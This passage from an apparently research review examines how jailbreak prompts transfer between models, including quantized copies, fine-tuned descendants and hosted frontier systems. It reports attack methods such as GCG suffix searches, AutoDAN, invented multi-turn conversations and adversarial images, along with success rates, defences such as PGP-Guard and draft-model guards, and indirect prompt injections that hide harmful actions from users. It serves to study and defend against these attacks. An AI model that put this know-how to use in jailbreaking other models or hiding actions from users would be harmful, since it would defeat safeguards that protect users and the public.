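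Real models do not compute identical functions, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They optimised "soft prompts", lists of numbers fed into a model in place of words, and these almost never transferred between separately developed models. They did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model with 3 billion weights, saved at different points during fine-tuning on three datasets. The average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for these versions and below 0.05 for separately developed models. Because the versions also shared an ancestor, the experiment does not show how much of the transfer was due to aligned activations and how much to common origin.

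Some separately developed models scored 0.99 on another measure, CKA, but the soft prompts still failed. Both CKA and Angell and colleagues' neighbour measure ignore rotations. This is a drawback for predicting internal attacks but not text jailbreaks, because each model converts text into its own activations.

Text attacks do not always transfer, however. Gupta and colleagues optimised adversarial suffixes on pairs of models that accept both images and text, then tried them on 14 others. The success rate of a single suffix ranged from 0% to 100%. There was some sign that suffixes transferred better between models built on the same language model.

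These explanations are compatible. A text jailbreak can transfer because both models receive the same words. Transfer is more likely if they process those words similarly, and the jailbreak succeeds if it moves the target model far enough from refusal. Tan and colleagues used a public model's activations to predict, with about 75% accuracy, which jailbreaks would work on a fine-tuned version they had held back. This is some evidence that activations contain useful information about transfer.

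### How far this applies to quantized copies

Angell and colleagues tested no quantized copies, so we can only infer from their results how such copies would behave. A quantized copy shares its original's pretraining run and safety training, and its activations line up with the original's without rotation. Rounding a finished model also changes it much less than the small numerical differences in Chang and colleagues' repeated runs, which could grow throughout training. A good 4-bit copy should therefore be far more similar to its original than most of the 20 models were to each other, and prompts that are strong on the copy should usually transfer to the original.

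The closest comparison in Chang and colleagues' study is between models that share a pretraining run. Only 75% of reliable prompts stayed reliable across these models, but much of that loss may be due to chance. A prompt that works exactly 90% of the time would meet the nine-in-ten standard for reliability in only about 68% of tests with 20 answers.

However, similarity on harmless prompts could miss changes in how often a model refuses harmful ones. Kadadekar found 4-bit copies that refused much less often than their originals but wrote ordinary text about as well. Such a copy might score high on the neighbour measure, and might even rank jailbreaks in the same order as the original, but many of the jailbreaks that work less reliably on the copy would fail on the original. Wang and colleagues also showed that a deliberate search can find prompts that work at only one precision. The inference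 from copy to original is therefore strongest for prompts that succeed on the copy nearly every time and that nobody tuned to it.

Someone with the weights of both models could measure the similarity directly. This is impossible when the target is a closed hosted model, because the provider does not reveal the model's activations.

### Draft models as a defence

The safeguard described earlier, in which a guard model checks a small model's draft replies, works only if jailbreaks transfer between models of very different sizes. Cai and colleagues tested this with six small models of 125 million to 1 billion parameters.

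Cai and colleagues first measured transfer from three large models to the small ones. For GCG, the joint rate (the share of all prompts that worked on both models) reached 88%. For AutoDAN, it was at most 53% and mostly below 20%. They conclude that GCG produces more general jailbreaks. However, GCG prompts lost the most effectiveness when Belkhiter and colleagues replayed them on compressed copies of Vicuna.

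The choice of target model probably explains much of this difference. GCG's highest rates were on OPT-125M, which never had refusal training, and on SmolLM-135M. A model that rarely refuses may answer a harmful request whatever suffix follows it, while AutoDAN's convoluted text may confuse a tiny model into giving an irrelevant reply. Some AutoDAN prompts may also never have worked on the large model. Size alone does not explain the results, because GCG prompts transferred much less well to SmolLM2-135M than to SmolLM-135M, which has the same number of weights.

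Cai and colleagues' main version of the defence drafts 20 replies and blocks the prompt if at least four (more than 15%) are unsafe. If the replies were independent, a jailbreak with a 10% chance of producing an unsafe reply each time would be blocked 13% of the time. At a 20% chance it would be blocked 59% of the time, and at 30%, 89%. Harmless prompts almost never produced unsafe replies, so even partial transfer is a useful signal.

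With drafts from OPT-125M, the system reduced the share of missed GCG attacks by an average of 57%, and of missed AutoDAN attacks by about 8%, compared with the same guard reading only the prompt. The check took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds. Waiting for the large model's full answer and checking that instead took up to 334 seconds with a quantized 72-billion-parameter Qwen.

The system let through 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as the guard alone. These prompts were ordinary questions about writing, reasoning and general knowledge, so the test does not show how often the system would block harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, such as asking for a scene in a crime novel.

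An attacker who knows about the system could look for prompts that work on the large model but not on the small one. Cai and colleagues argue that this is difficult because the two models tokenize text differently, but many AutoDAN prompts got past the system without being designed to.

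## A public checkpoint and the private models fine-tuned from it

Companies often build a hosted product by fine-tuning an open-weight model and keeping the new weights private. Outsiders may still know which public model the company started from. Tan and colleagues mention that Replit and Phind, which make coding tools, have named their base models, and cite methods that identify a hosted model's origin from its replies with over 90% accuracy. An attacker can then download the public model (the parent) and look for jailbreaks that also work on the private one (the descendant).

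Tan and colleagues tested this with eight public chat models of 7 to 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one separately on five harmless datasets, with one pass through each: Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions), Code Alpaca and CodeEvol (programming), and GSM8K (school maths problems). The resulting 40 models are research models without the filters of a commercial service. Tan and colleagues call the parent models "pretrained", but all of them had already had safety training, so the results may not apply to a company that starts from a raw text predictor and adds its own safety training.

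### Replayed prompts and new searches

The table shows results for GCG, which searches for adversarial suffixes, on requests from HarmBench, a public list. Figures for descendants are averages over the five datasets. The last two columns give transfer rates, calculated from the joint rates, for GCG and for AutoDAN, which produces readable prompts.

| Parent | GCG success on parent (%) | New GCG search on descendants (%) | Parent's GCG prompts, joint rate (%) | GCG transfer rate | AutoDAN transfer rate |
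|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 47 | 48.8 | 25.0 | 53% | 46% |
| Llama-2 13B | 28 | 27.2 | 11.6 | 41% | 55% |
| Llama-3 8B | 68 | 70.0 | 24.2 | 36% | 43% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 63 | 64.6 | 25.2 | 40% | 78% |
| Qwen 7B | 56 | 57.0 | 17.0 | 30% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63 | 62.0 | 31.0 | 49% | 66% |
| Gemma 7B | 41 | 41.8 | 16.2 | 40% | 53% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70 | 68.6 | 40.8 | 58% | 62% |

On average, 43% of the GCG prompts and 58% of the AutoDAN prompts that worked on a parent also worked on its descendants. New GCG searches succeeded about as often on the descendants as on the parents, so fine-tuning had not made the models harder to attack. The prompts that failed were unsuited to the descendant, as many of Belkhiter and colleagues' prompts were unsuited to the compressed copies of Vicuna.

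Fine-tuning also had not weakened the models' refusals much. Without a jailbreak, they still refused nearly all harmful requests from AdvBench, another public list. The jailbreaks that transferred therefore seem to exploit weaknesses that the fine-tuned models inherited from the public checkpoint.

### Prompts from other parents

Inheritance also implies that a model's own parent should be a better source of jailbreaks than an unrelated model. Tan and colleagues' results support this. Prompts from a version of GCG that searches on Llama-2 7B and Vicuna 7B together had a joint rate of 38.4% on descendants of Llama-2 7B, but only 1.2% on descendants of Llama-2 13B and 2.2% on those of Llama-3 8B. On descendants of the other five parents, the rate ranged from 3.0% to 23.6%. The low rate for Llama-2 13B is striking because the same developer released it alongside the 7B model, although it was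 also the hardest of the eight parents to attack with GCG. *Misrouter* (2026) also reports better transfer from public models to their fine-tuned variants than to unrelated models.

However, the advantage of the true parent depends on the attack. In an earlier version of their paper, Tan and colleagues used their own attack to make prompts on Llama-2 7B. Those prompts worked on 54% to 69% of requests to the model's descendants, while prompts made on five other parents worked on 0% to 4%. The team concluded that an attacker needs to know the target's parent. In the revised paper, they changed the attack. Prompts from the true parent then worked 66% to 78% of the time, and prompts from other parents often worked more than 60% of the time. The results may have changed because the revised attack produces fluent text, while the earlier one searched for suffixes much as GCG does. An exact parent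 seems to matter most for attacks that rely on details specific to one model's weights.

### How transfer varies with the fine-tuning

The earlier version also gives counts for each dataset. Tan and colleagues generated 250 GCG prompts on each of four parent models and counted how many worked on each descendant.

| Parent | Worked on parent | Alpaca | Dolly | Code Alpaca | CodeEvol | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
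| Llama-2 7B | 88 | 75 | 68 | 78 | 73 | 77 |
| Llama-3 8B | 96 | 51 | 38 | 68 | 77 | 53 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 107 | 92 | 83 | 114 | 109 | 86 |
| Gemma 7B | 100 | 75 | 79 | 51 | 41 | 39 |

No fine-tuning dataset consistently protected the descendant. The Llama-3 and DeepSeek descendants were most exposed after training on code, and the Gemma descendant after training on general instructions. Tan and colleagues say that prompts which fail on a parent rarely work on its descendants. There were exceptions with DeepSeek, where 114 prompts worked on the Code Alpaca descendant and 107 on the parent, so at least seven worked only on the descendant.

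They tested other kinds of fine-tuning only with their own attack. One was LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Joint rates for LoRA descendants of two 70-billion-weight Llama models were 52% to 64%, compared with 58% to 97% for fully fine-tuned descendants of the eight smaller parents. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes over the data made little difference. The attack also remained effective after further training on human preferences and after the descendant was quantized to 8 or 4 bits.

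Someone testing at home would usually have a compressed copy of the parent, so a prompt found on it would have to keep working despite both the change in precision and the fine-tuning. If 80% of prompts still worked after the first change and 43% after the second, and the two were independent, about 34% would work after both. The real share could be higher, because strong prompts are more likely to keep working after each change. Tan and colleagues compressed only the targets, so their results do not test this combination.

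### Predicting transfer from the parent's internal states

Tan and colleagues predicted transfer with a linear classifier. They ran each prompt through the parent model, recorded the activations h at one layer, and trained the classifier to find weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for prompts that transfer and negative for those that don't. This works only if a roughly flat boundary separates the two groups' activations.

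In the revised paper, the classifier was trained on all but one of the parent's descendants and tested on the one left out. Its accuracy was higher in the parent's later layers. This suggests that part of what makes a prompt transferable is already present in the parent and does not depend on a particular fine-tuning dataset. Angell and colleagues' link between similar representations and shared weaknesses is consistent with this.

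But the classifier may partly be detecting which prompts work on the parent. In the earlier version, it predicted transfer from Llama-2 7B to the Alpaca descendant with 86.4% accuracy. Of the 250 prompts, 88 worked on the parent and 75 on the descendant. If all 75 were among the 88, the rule "a prompt transfers if it worked on the parent" would be wrong for only 13 prompts, giving about 95% accuracy. A stricter test would train and test the classifier only on prompts that had worked on the parent.

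A search guided by the classifier's output found jailbreaks that transferred far more often than those from standard methods. This is some evidence that the activations matter for transfer, although the guided search also succeeded more often on the parent models. Two human readers checked 50 of the guided search's successes on the Alpaca fine-tune of Llama-2 7B and judged that 37 contained specific harmful content and the other 13 were vague or incomplete.

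### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself

A descendant may also answer harmful requests because fine-tuning has weakened its safety training. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning, Quantization, and LLMs*, compared public models with descendants that other people had published. They generated new attack prompts for each model using TAP, a method related to PAIR, so they measured how easy each model was to jailbreak, not whether prompts found on one model worked on another.

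The attack succeeded on 64% of 50 requests with Llama-3.1 8B and on 100% with both of its descendants. With Llama-3 8B, it succeeded on 62%, compared with 100% for three general-purpose descendants and 68% for a descendant that writes database queries. One of those three general-purpose models belongs to the Dolphin series, whose developer deliberately removed refusals from the training data. The Dolphin models fine-tuned from Qwen2 7B and Mistral 7B also reached 100%, but the attack already succeeded on every request with their parents. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a later study of public descendants, also includes models that were deliberately made unsafe. Averages over such collections therefore overstate the effect of harmless fine-tuning.

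Kumar and colleagues' success rates are hard to compare with those of other studies. Tan and colleagues also used TAP on AdvBench requests, and it succeeded on only 3% of them with Llama-3 8B. The two teams used different judges, and Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write the prompts and to judge the answers.

The researchers also tested compressed copies of three Llama models. At 2 bits, the attack succeeded on 86% to 96% of requests, compared with 48% to 64% for the originals. At 4 and 8 bits, it succeeded less often than on the originals for the two newer models and slightly more often for Llama-2. When the researchers added filters made by their own company, Enkrypt AI, the success rate fell to 0% for every model. They do not report how many harmless prompts the filters blocked. Even so, a fine-tuned model that is easy to jailbreak on its own may be much harder to jailbreak inside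 a product with filters.

Newer measurements show that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, but does not always do so. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested LoRA on seven chat models, with three random seeds for each dataset. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and Code Alpaca in 15. The median increases in harmful compliance were 22, 22 and 15 percentage points, respectively. Data for narrow tasks mostly changed compliance by a few points, although GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that training on GSM8K made Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B substantially less safe.

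These results conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that refusals stayed almost intact after training on the same datasets. Differences in models, training settings and test requests could all contribute to the conflict. AdvBench requests are blatant, so a model can keep refusing them while becoming more willing to answer subtler ones. Chance matters too, since changing only the random seed shifted compliance by up to 26 points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), which compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, also found that safety scores varied with the seed and with how randomly the model chose its tokens.

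*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a possible way for harmless fine-tuning data to weaken a model's refusals. Models tend to refuse some harmless requests because they look dangerous, and training a model to answer them counteracts its tendency to refuse. The experiment used 100 Alpaca examples, with the instructions reworded in four ways that Llama-3.1 8B refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the time and the original harmless answers left unchanged. Fine-tuning on these sets gave harm scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively, compared with 1.01 before fine-tuning and 1.00 after training on the original wording. A company that fine-tunes on many such requests, for example about medicines or computer security, might therefore weaken its model's refusals even if its data contain nothing harmful.

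Testing only in English can also miss the loss. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training Gemma-3 4B on other languages generally made it comply less with harmful English requests. But after training on Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before.

The baseline of plain requests described earlier helps show whether a jailbreak transferred or the fine-tuned model just refuses less. If 60 of 100 jailbreak prompts carry over from the public checkpoint, but the fine-tuned model also answers 45 of those requests without the jailbreak, as few as 15 of the successes may have depended on it. Weakened refusals therefore raise the measured transfer rate and make it poorer evidence that the model inherited the checkpoint's vulnerabilities.

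### PGP-Guard

Tan and colleagues propose PGP-Guard, a defence that a company applies to the public weights before fine-tuning them. It reorders parts of the network, rescales some weights by secret amounts, and makes opposite changes elsewhere to keep the model's output the same. For example, doubling the 2 and halving the 3 in 2 × 3 still gives 6.

Fine-tuning then changes the two versions differently. To increase a product, gradient-based training raises each factor in proportion to the other. If it adds a tenth of the other factor, 2 × 3 becomes 2.3 × 3.2 = 7.36, while 4 × 1.5 becomes 4.15 × 1.9 ≈ 7.89. Reordering alone would not do this, so the rescaling probably causes most of the difference.

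The table shows the joint rate for Tan and colleagues' own attack under several defences, averaged over the descendants of all eight parents.

| Defence | Joint rate |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Rejecting prompts made of improbable text | 76% |
| Showing the model example refusals before each prompt | 70% |
| Adding a safety reminder to each prompt | 70% |
| Adding 1,000 refusals to the fine-tuning data | 65% |
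| Adding 1,000 examples that identify the user's intent | 60% |
| Circuit breakers (training that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers) | 59% |
| PGP-Guard | 26% |

PGP-Guard removed about two-thirds of the transfer, far more than any alternative, with little measured loss of usefulness. On descendants of Llama-2 7B, accuracy on GSM8K was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it. For the model trained on Code Alpaca, the defence lowered the share of valid Python code from 83.1% to 80.0%, and a similar measure for CodeEvol fell from 100% to 96.1%. These coding tests check only whether the syntax is valid, so they could miss programs that run but give wrong results.

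An attacker could try to guess the secret changes, apply them to the public model and fine-tune a surrogate. Tan and colleagues made ten random guesses for each of three parents, and each guess took about 12 GPU-hours. The best guesses averaged a joint rate of 29.9%, compared with about 25% for the same parents without guessing. Someone who obtained the protected weights could probably recover the changes, so the company has to keep those weights private. It also has to fine-tune again to protect an existing product.

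How the defence works is less clear. Tan and colleagues argue that it disrupts the representations their attack exploits, but the attack reaches the descendant only as text. Before fine-tuning, the rescaled model gives the same answers as the public one, so it has the same jailbreaks. The protection must come from what fine-tuning does afterwards, yet the usefulness scores barely change. A new search for jailbreaks on the protected descendants would show whether they have fewer weaknesses or just different ones. Tan and colleagues report results only against their own attack, so it is unknown whether PGP-Guard stops role-play stories and other handwritten jailbreaks, which were never tuned to the parent's weights.

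## From small open models to hosted frontier systems, 2023 to 2026

The weights of the best-known hosted systems, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, are not public. A local tester therefore has to use an unrelated model, which may differ from the hosted system in all five ways listed at the start. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether jailbreaks transfer from such models to hosted systems, with results ranging from near-total success to no effect.

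### The first suffixes and their retests

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, the suffix search that many later studies use. Zou and colleagues ran it on small open models, mainly versions of Vicuna, and reported that the suffixes also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. The GPT models were especially vulnerable. They thought this might be because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, Vicuna was in effect a distilled surrogate of the kind that Angell and colleagues later built deliberately.

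However, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) found in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* that such suffixes were unreliable on models trained with preference data (records of which of two answers people or other models preferred). Models trained only to imitate example answers, such as Vicuna, were easier to attack.

Two later studies explain part of the failure. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that a tuned prompt diverts the source model's attention from the harmful part of a request by exploiting details of that model's weights, so another model may still detect the harmful part. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor transfer to the goal of the search. GCG rewards text that makes the source model begin its answer with particular words, which ties the result to that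 model's way of answering. With a looser goal, average success on a group of other models rose from 18.4% to 50.3%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, adds that transfer can weaken when models have different architectures or tokenizers, or when the target has strong safety training.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, retested GCG suffixes on six models. They made up to 15 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. Plain requests got the same number of attempts. The judge was a language model trained to recognise harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

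| Target | Released | Plain request | GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 56 | 99 |
| Vicuna | 2023 | 83 | 100 |
| Llama-2 | 2023 | 7 | 42 |
| Llama-3 | 2024 | 22 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 7 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 5 | 2 |

The suffixes still worked on GPT-3.5, one of the models on which Zou and colleagues had reported success. On GPT-4o the gain over plain requests was only 8 points, which could be chance, and on Claude Sonnet 4 there was no gain. GPT-3.5 also answered more of the plain requests when they were repeated, 46% within five attempts, 56% within 15 and 67% within 80.

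One exception was a set of ready-made attacks from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), which succeeded on 44% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 but only 9% of those to GPT-4o. So a newer model can resist most transferred attacks and still be vulnerable to one kind.

Attacks that nobody had tuned on a local model did even better. With up to 36 attempts per request, one handwritten disguise succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% of those to Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 8% and 6% for plain requests. But handwritten prompts can stop working on newer models. Two well-known personas that worked on 33% and 64% of requests to GPT-3.5 worked on at most 1% of requests to the two newer models, a lower rate than for plain requests. Luo and Han think developers have trained their models to resist fixed personas.

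### A 14-billion-weight Qwen against nine hosted models

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, and tested them on 45 other models, nine of them hosted and closed. They ran the Qwen model in BF16, so their results include no loss from quantization.

The researchers started from 169 machine-written jailbreak prompts, one for each selected combination of harm, setting and type of attack. They then altered each prompt using two searches for text that made Qwen more likely to comply. One search favoured prompts whose effect was stable under small changes, while the other favoured prompts whose effect was sensitive to them. Both searches adjusted the numbers that represent tokens inside the model, then converted the result back into words that could be sent to a hosted model.

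A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Hosted target | Released | Stable prompts | Sensitive prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 13.7 | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 16.1 | 25.5 | 20.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 18.9 | 29.5 | 24.2 |
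| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 23.4 | 35.6 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 25.5 | 40.3 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 28.9 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 28.1 | 44.5 | 36.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 32.4 | 46.0 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 38.2 | 56.8 | 47.5 |

Resistance to jailbreaks depended more on the developer than on the release date. All three Claude models were harder to jailbreak than any GPT or Gemini model, and Gemini 3 Pro was easier to jailbreak than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues list safety training, model size and the providers' filters as possible reasons, and note that their experiment cannot separate the effects of these factors.

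These figures are reported as transfer success rates, but the denominator is all 169 prompts, including those that failed on Qwen. The stable prompts succeeded on Qwen about 70% of the time. At most about a fifth of those successes can also have worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

A more serious gap is that the paper does not report how often the hosted models answered the 169 starting prompts, which were already jailbreaks, before the search. For the 36 open targets, it reports average success rates of 22% for the starting prompts and 46% for the transferred ones, so the search on Qwen accounts for only about half of the successes. Llama-3.2 11B answered 24% of each set. If the hosted models behaved similarly, much of the 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 could come from prompts that would have worked without the search.

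Some of the open-model results are also hard to explain. Wu and colleagues ran the same searches directly on each open target. This should work better than reusing prompts from Qwen2.5-14B, but it worked worse on 17 of the 36 targets. For Qwen2.5-32B, direct searches averaged 20.1% and reused prompts averaged 56.5%. Either the direct searches failed in some way on these models, or the two sets of figures are not comparable.

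The sensitive prompts transferred better to every target, which is also surprising. On the earlier account of margin, stable prompts, which small changes do not disturb, should be more likely to work on another model. Wu and colleagues suggest that the stable prompts fit Qwen too closely, as prompts selected for high success on one model tend to. The conversion to words complicates both explanations. It cut average success on Qwen from 37.1% to 30.3% in a separate check, and a state that is stable before conversion may not be stable afterwards.

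The judge adds some uncertainty because the published template gives it only the answer, so it can assess whether the text looks unsafe but not whether the text fulfills the request.

### Forty conversations from gpt-oss-120B

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher transfer to some of the same developers' models. The source model was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, from August 2025. Its mostly 4-bit weights make it more like a compressed local model than the other source models in these tests, but it takes up about 60 gigabytes, more than a consumer graphics card holds.

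The jailbreaks are invented conversations, written by a language model, that end in a harmful request. A search kept and varied the ones that got the most harmful answers. The judge scored answers from 0 to 5. A score of 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could use with a little more research, and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could follow. The researchers took 40 conversations that had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120B and sent them unchanged to five hosted models.

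| Hosted target | Released | Scored 4 or 5 (of 40) | Scored 5 (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 36 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 28 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 28 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | By May 2026 | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | By May 2026 | 6 | 2 |

Every conversation had worked on the source model, so these are true transfer rates. By the looser standard, the rate is 70% for GPT-5 and 17.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. If a success must score 5 on the target, as it did on the source, GPT-5's rate falls to 17.5%. Some drop was to be expected because the researchers had selected the conversations for their top scores.

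The judge was gpt-oss-120B, which had already scored its own answers during the search, so the 40 conversations may partly reflect its scoring biases. Nobody checked its scores by hand. It is also unclear where the 40 came from, because the search stopped on each request as soon as a conversation scored 5, which happened for only 36 of the 50 requests.

Again there is no baseline for the hosted models, and results on gpt-oss-120B show why one is needed. The model gave no answers scoring 4 or 5 to the 50 requests in their original wording. In another experiment, the researchers sent only the last message of each conversation, and 48% succeeded. The search had presumably reworded the requests to sound more acceptable. GPT-5 might have answered some of those reworded requests without the invented conversation, or the rewording might have made some of them less harmful.

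Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0 on 26 of the 40 conversations. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute Claude's resistance to Anthropic's safety training, but filters could produce the same result. The conversations from OpenAI's model worked as often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on GPT-5, so jailbreaks can transfer between models from different developers.

The same study took conversations found on each of four open models and tested them on the other three. The table gives the percentage that scored 4 or 5 on the target model.

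| Found on | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20B | Llama-3.1 70B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82 | – | 70 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 92 | 8 | – | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70 | 72 | 46 | – |

Model size alone does not explain these figures. Jailbreak conversations from the 8-billion-weight Qwen worked in 64% of attempts on the 70-billion-weight Llama, but in only 16% on the much smaller gpt-oss-20B. Across all the attack methods in the study, both gpt-oss models were harder to jailbreak than Llama, which was harder than Qwen. Most of the low transfer rates are for prompts moved from an easier model to a harder one. The 92% rate from Llama to Qwen overstates transfer, because Qwen answered about a third of the plain requests anyway.

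Someone with one graphics card would naturally use gpt-oss-20B as a stand-in for gpt-oss-120B. It was the best of the three sources, but only a quarter of its conversations succeeded on the larger model. When conversations from gpt-oss-120B were tried on gpt-oss-20B, 72% succeeded.

A large open model can be a poor guide to which attacks work on the same developer's hosted model. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran many published attack methods on a range of models. The methods appear to have produced new prompts for each model, so the results show whether a method works on both models rather than whether a prompt transfers between them. One method succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1 and on none to gpt-oss-120B. A group of prompt formats averaged 65.2% success on GPT-5.1 and 2.1% on gpt-oss-120B. A tester who tried these on gpt-oss-120B first would have discarded some of the methods that worked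 best on GPT-5.1.

### One image and the plain-request baseline

Many hosted models accept images as well as text, and pixels are easier to adjust gradually than words. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for one image that would help jailbreak a model whatever harmful request came with it. Their method, UltraBreak, used Qwen2-VL-7B as the source model.

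Like Yang and colleagues, they found that jailbreaks transfer less well when the search requires exact words from the source model. When the search instead rewarded answers with a similar meaning, average success on other open models rose from 56% to 72% on one set of requests and from 40% to 58% on another.

The table shows what happened on hosted models, in per cent. A trained judge classified the answers.

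| Hosted target | Released | Plain request | With UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | 26 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | July 2025 | 28 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 24 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 | 20 |

The attack raised compliance by 10 to 14 percentage points on the three small, cheap models. It had no clear effect on GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 10 points less often when the attack was used. Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had about 50 requests. If so, the gain on GPT-5 is one extra answer, and the drop on Claude could be chance.

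The 26% success rate on GPT-5 would look like moderate transfer if the table left out the column for plain requests. The plain rates are high partly because the requests are fairly mild. Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful ones when they tested commercial models, to limit the ethical risk and avoid a ban. The omission also makes their success rates hard to compare with those of *JailBound* or *ContextualJailbreak*, which used different requests and judges.

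Cui and colleagues think the source model was too small. Among open Qwen models, images found on a 7-billion-weight model transferred better than those found on a 2-billion-weight one, and smaller targets were easier to attack. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also differ from the open models in their safety training and filters. In the gpt-oss results, a 20-billion-weight model resisted prompts better than a 70-billion-weight one, which suggests that these differences can matter more than size.

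### Attacks that beat the most resistant model

The clearest evidence that transfer depends on direction comes from indirect prompt injection, a related attack in which the harmful instructions are in something the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page, rather than in the user's message. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 such attempts against 13 models. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and its reply hid this from the user.

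The attacks succeeded 8,648 times. They succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025). The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

Only 44 of the replayed attacks had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5, but they worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1 (November 2025) or Grok 4 (July 2025) worked on Claude Opus 4.5 only 1% to 5% of the time. Those three are also hosted frontier models and were among the harder ones to attack. The Qwen3 VL result is the closest to a local tester's situation, because Qwen3 VL is an open-weight model (September 2025, 235 billion weights). None of the attacks that had beaten it worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models.

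Dziemian and colleagues conclude that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more basic weaknesses that many models share. This resembles the earlier example, where a prompt strong enough for the harder of two models also works on the easier one. But at least three features of the competition could exaggerate the difference.

First, the attacks come from different scenarios. In the main rounds, participants beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in only 13 of 37 scenarios, so the 44 attacks that beat it all come from those 13. Other models may be weak in those scenarios too. Attacks on Qwen3 VL came from a wider range. If they were spread evenly over all 37 scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 could not be beaten in the other 24, at most 35% of them could have transferred to it. Comparing the models only on the 13 shared scenarios would remove this effect.

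Second, participants could move between models. Someone who found an attack that worked on several easy models could adapt it for Claude Opus 4.5. The adapted attack would then count as an attack on Claude Opus 4.5 that transfers widely, even though it was first found on the easier models. The organisers acknowledge that this may inflate measured transfer. One family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

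Third, many attacks failed when the organisers replayed them on the same model they had originally broken. On Claude and GPT models, replayed attacks succeeded at least half the time, so a transfer rate of 44% is not far below what repeating an attack on the same model might achieve. This baseline also makes the 0% to 5% transfer rate into Claude Opus 4.5 more convincing, because chance failures at this rate could not account for so large a drop.

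The competition also gave attackers more information than they would normally have, including the full conversation before the attack, and most of the models ran with reasoning turned off. These conditions affect estimates of how often attacks would succeed in practice more than they affect the comparison between models.

*VERA-V* (2025), a study of jailbreaks that combine images and text, gives a similar explanation for why attacks found on weaker models do not transfer to stronger ones. It also reports an exception, in which attacks found on GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) usually worked on the larger GPT-4o (May 2024), while attacks found on GPT-4o worked less reliably on GPT-4o-mini. The paper suggests that the smaller model refuses at least as firmly as the larger one. If so, models that are hard to jailbreak would be useful sources of attacks whatever their size, but finding a first successful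 attack on them would take longer.

### From GPT-5-mini to GPT-5

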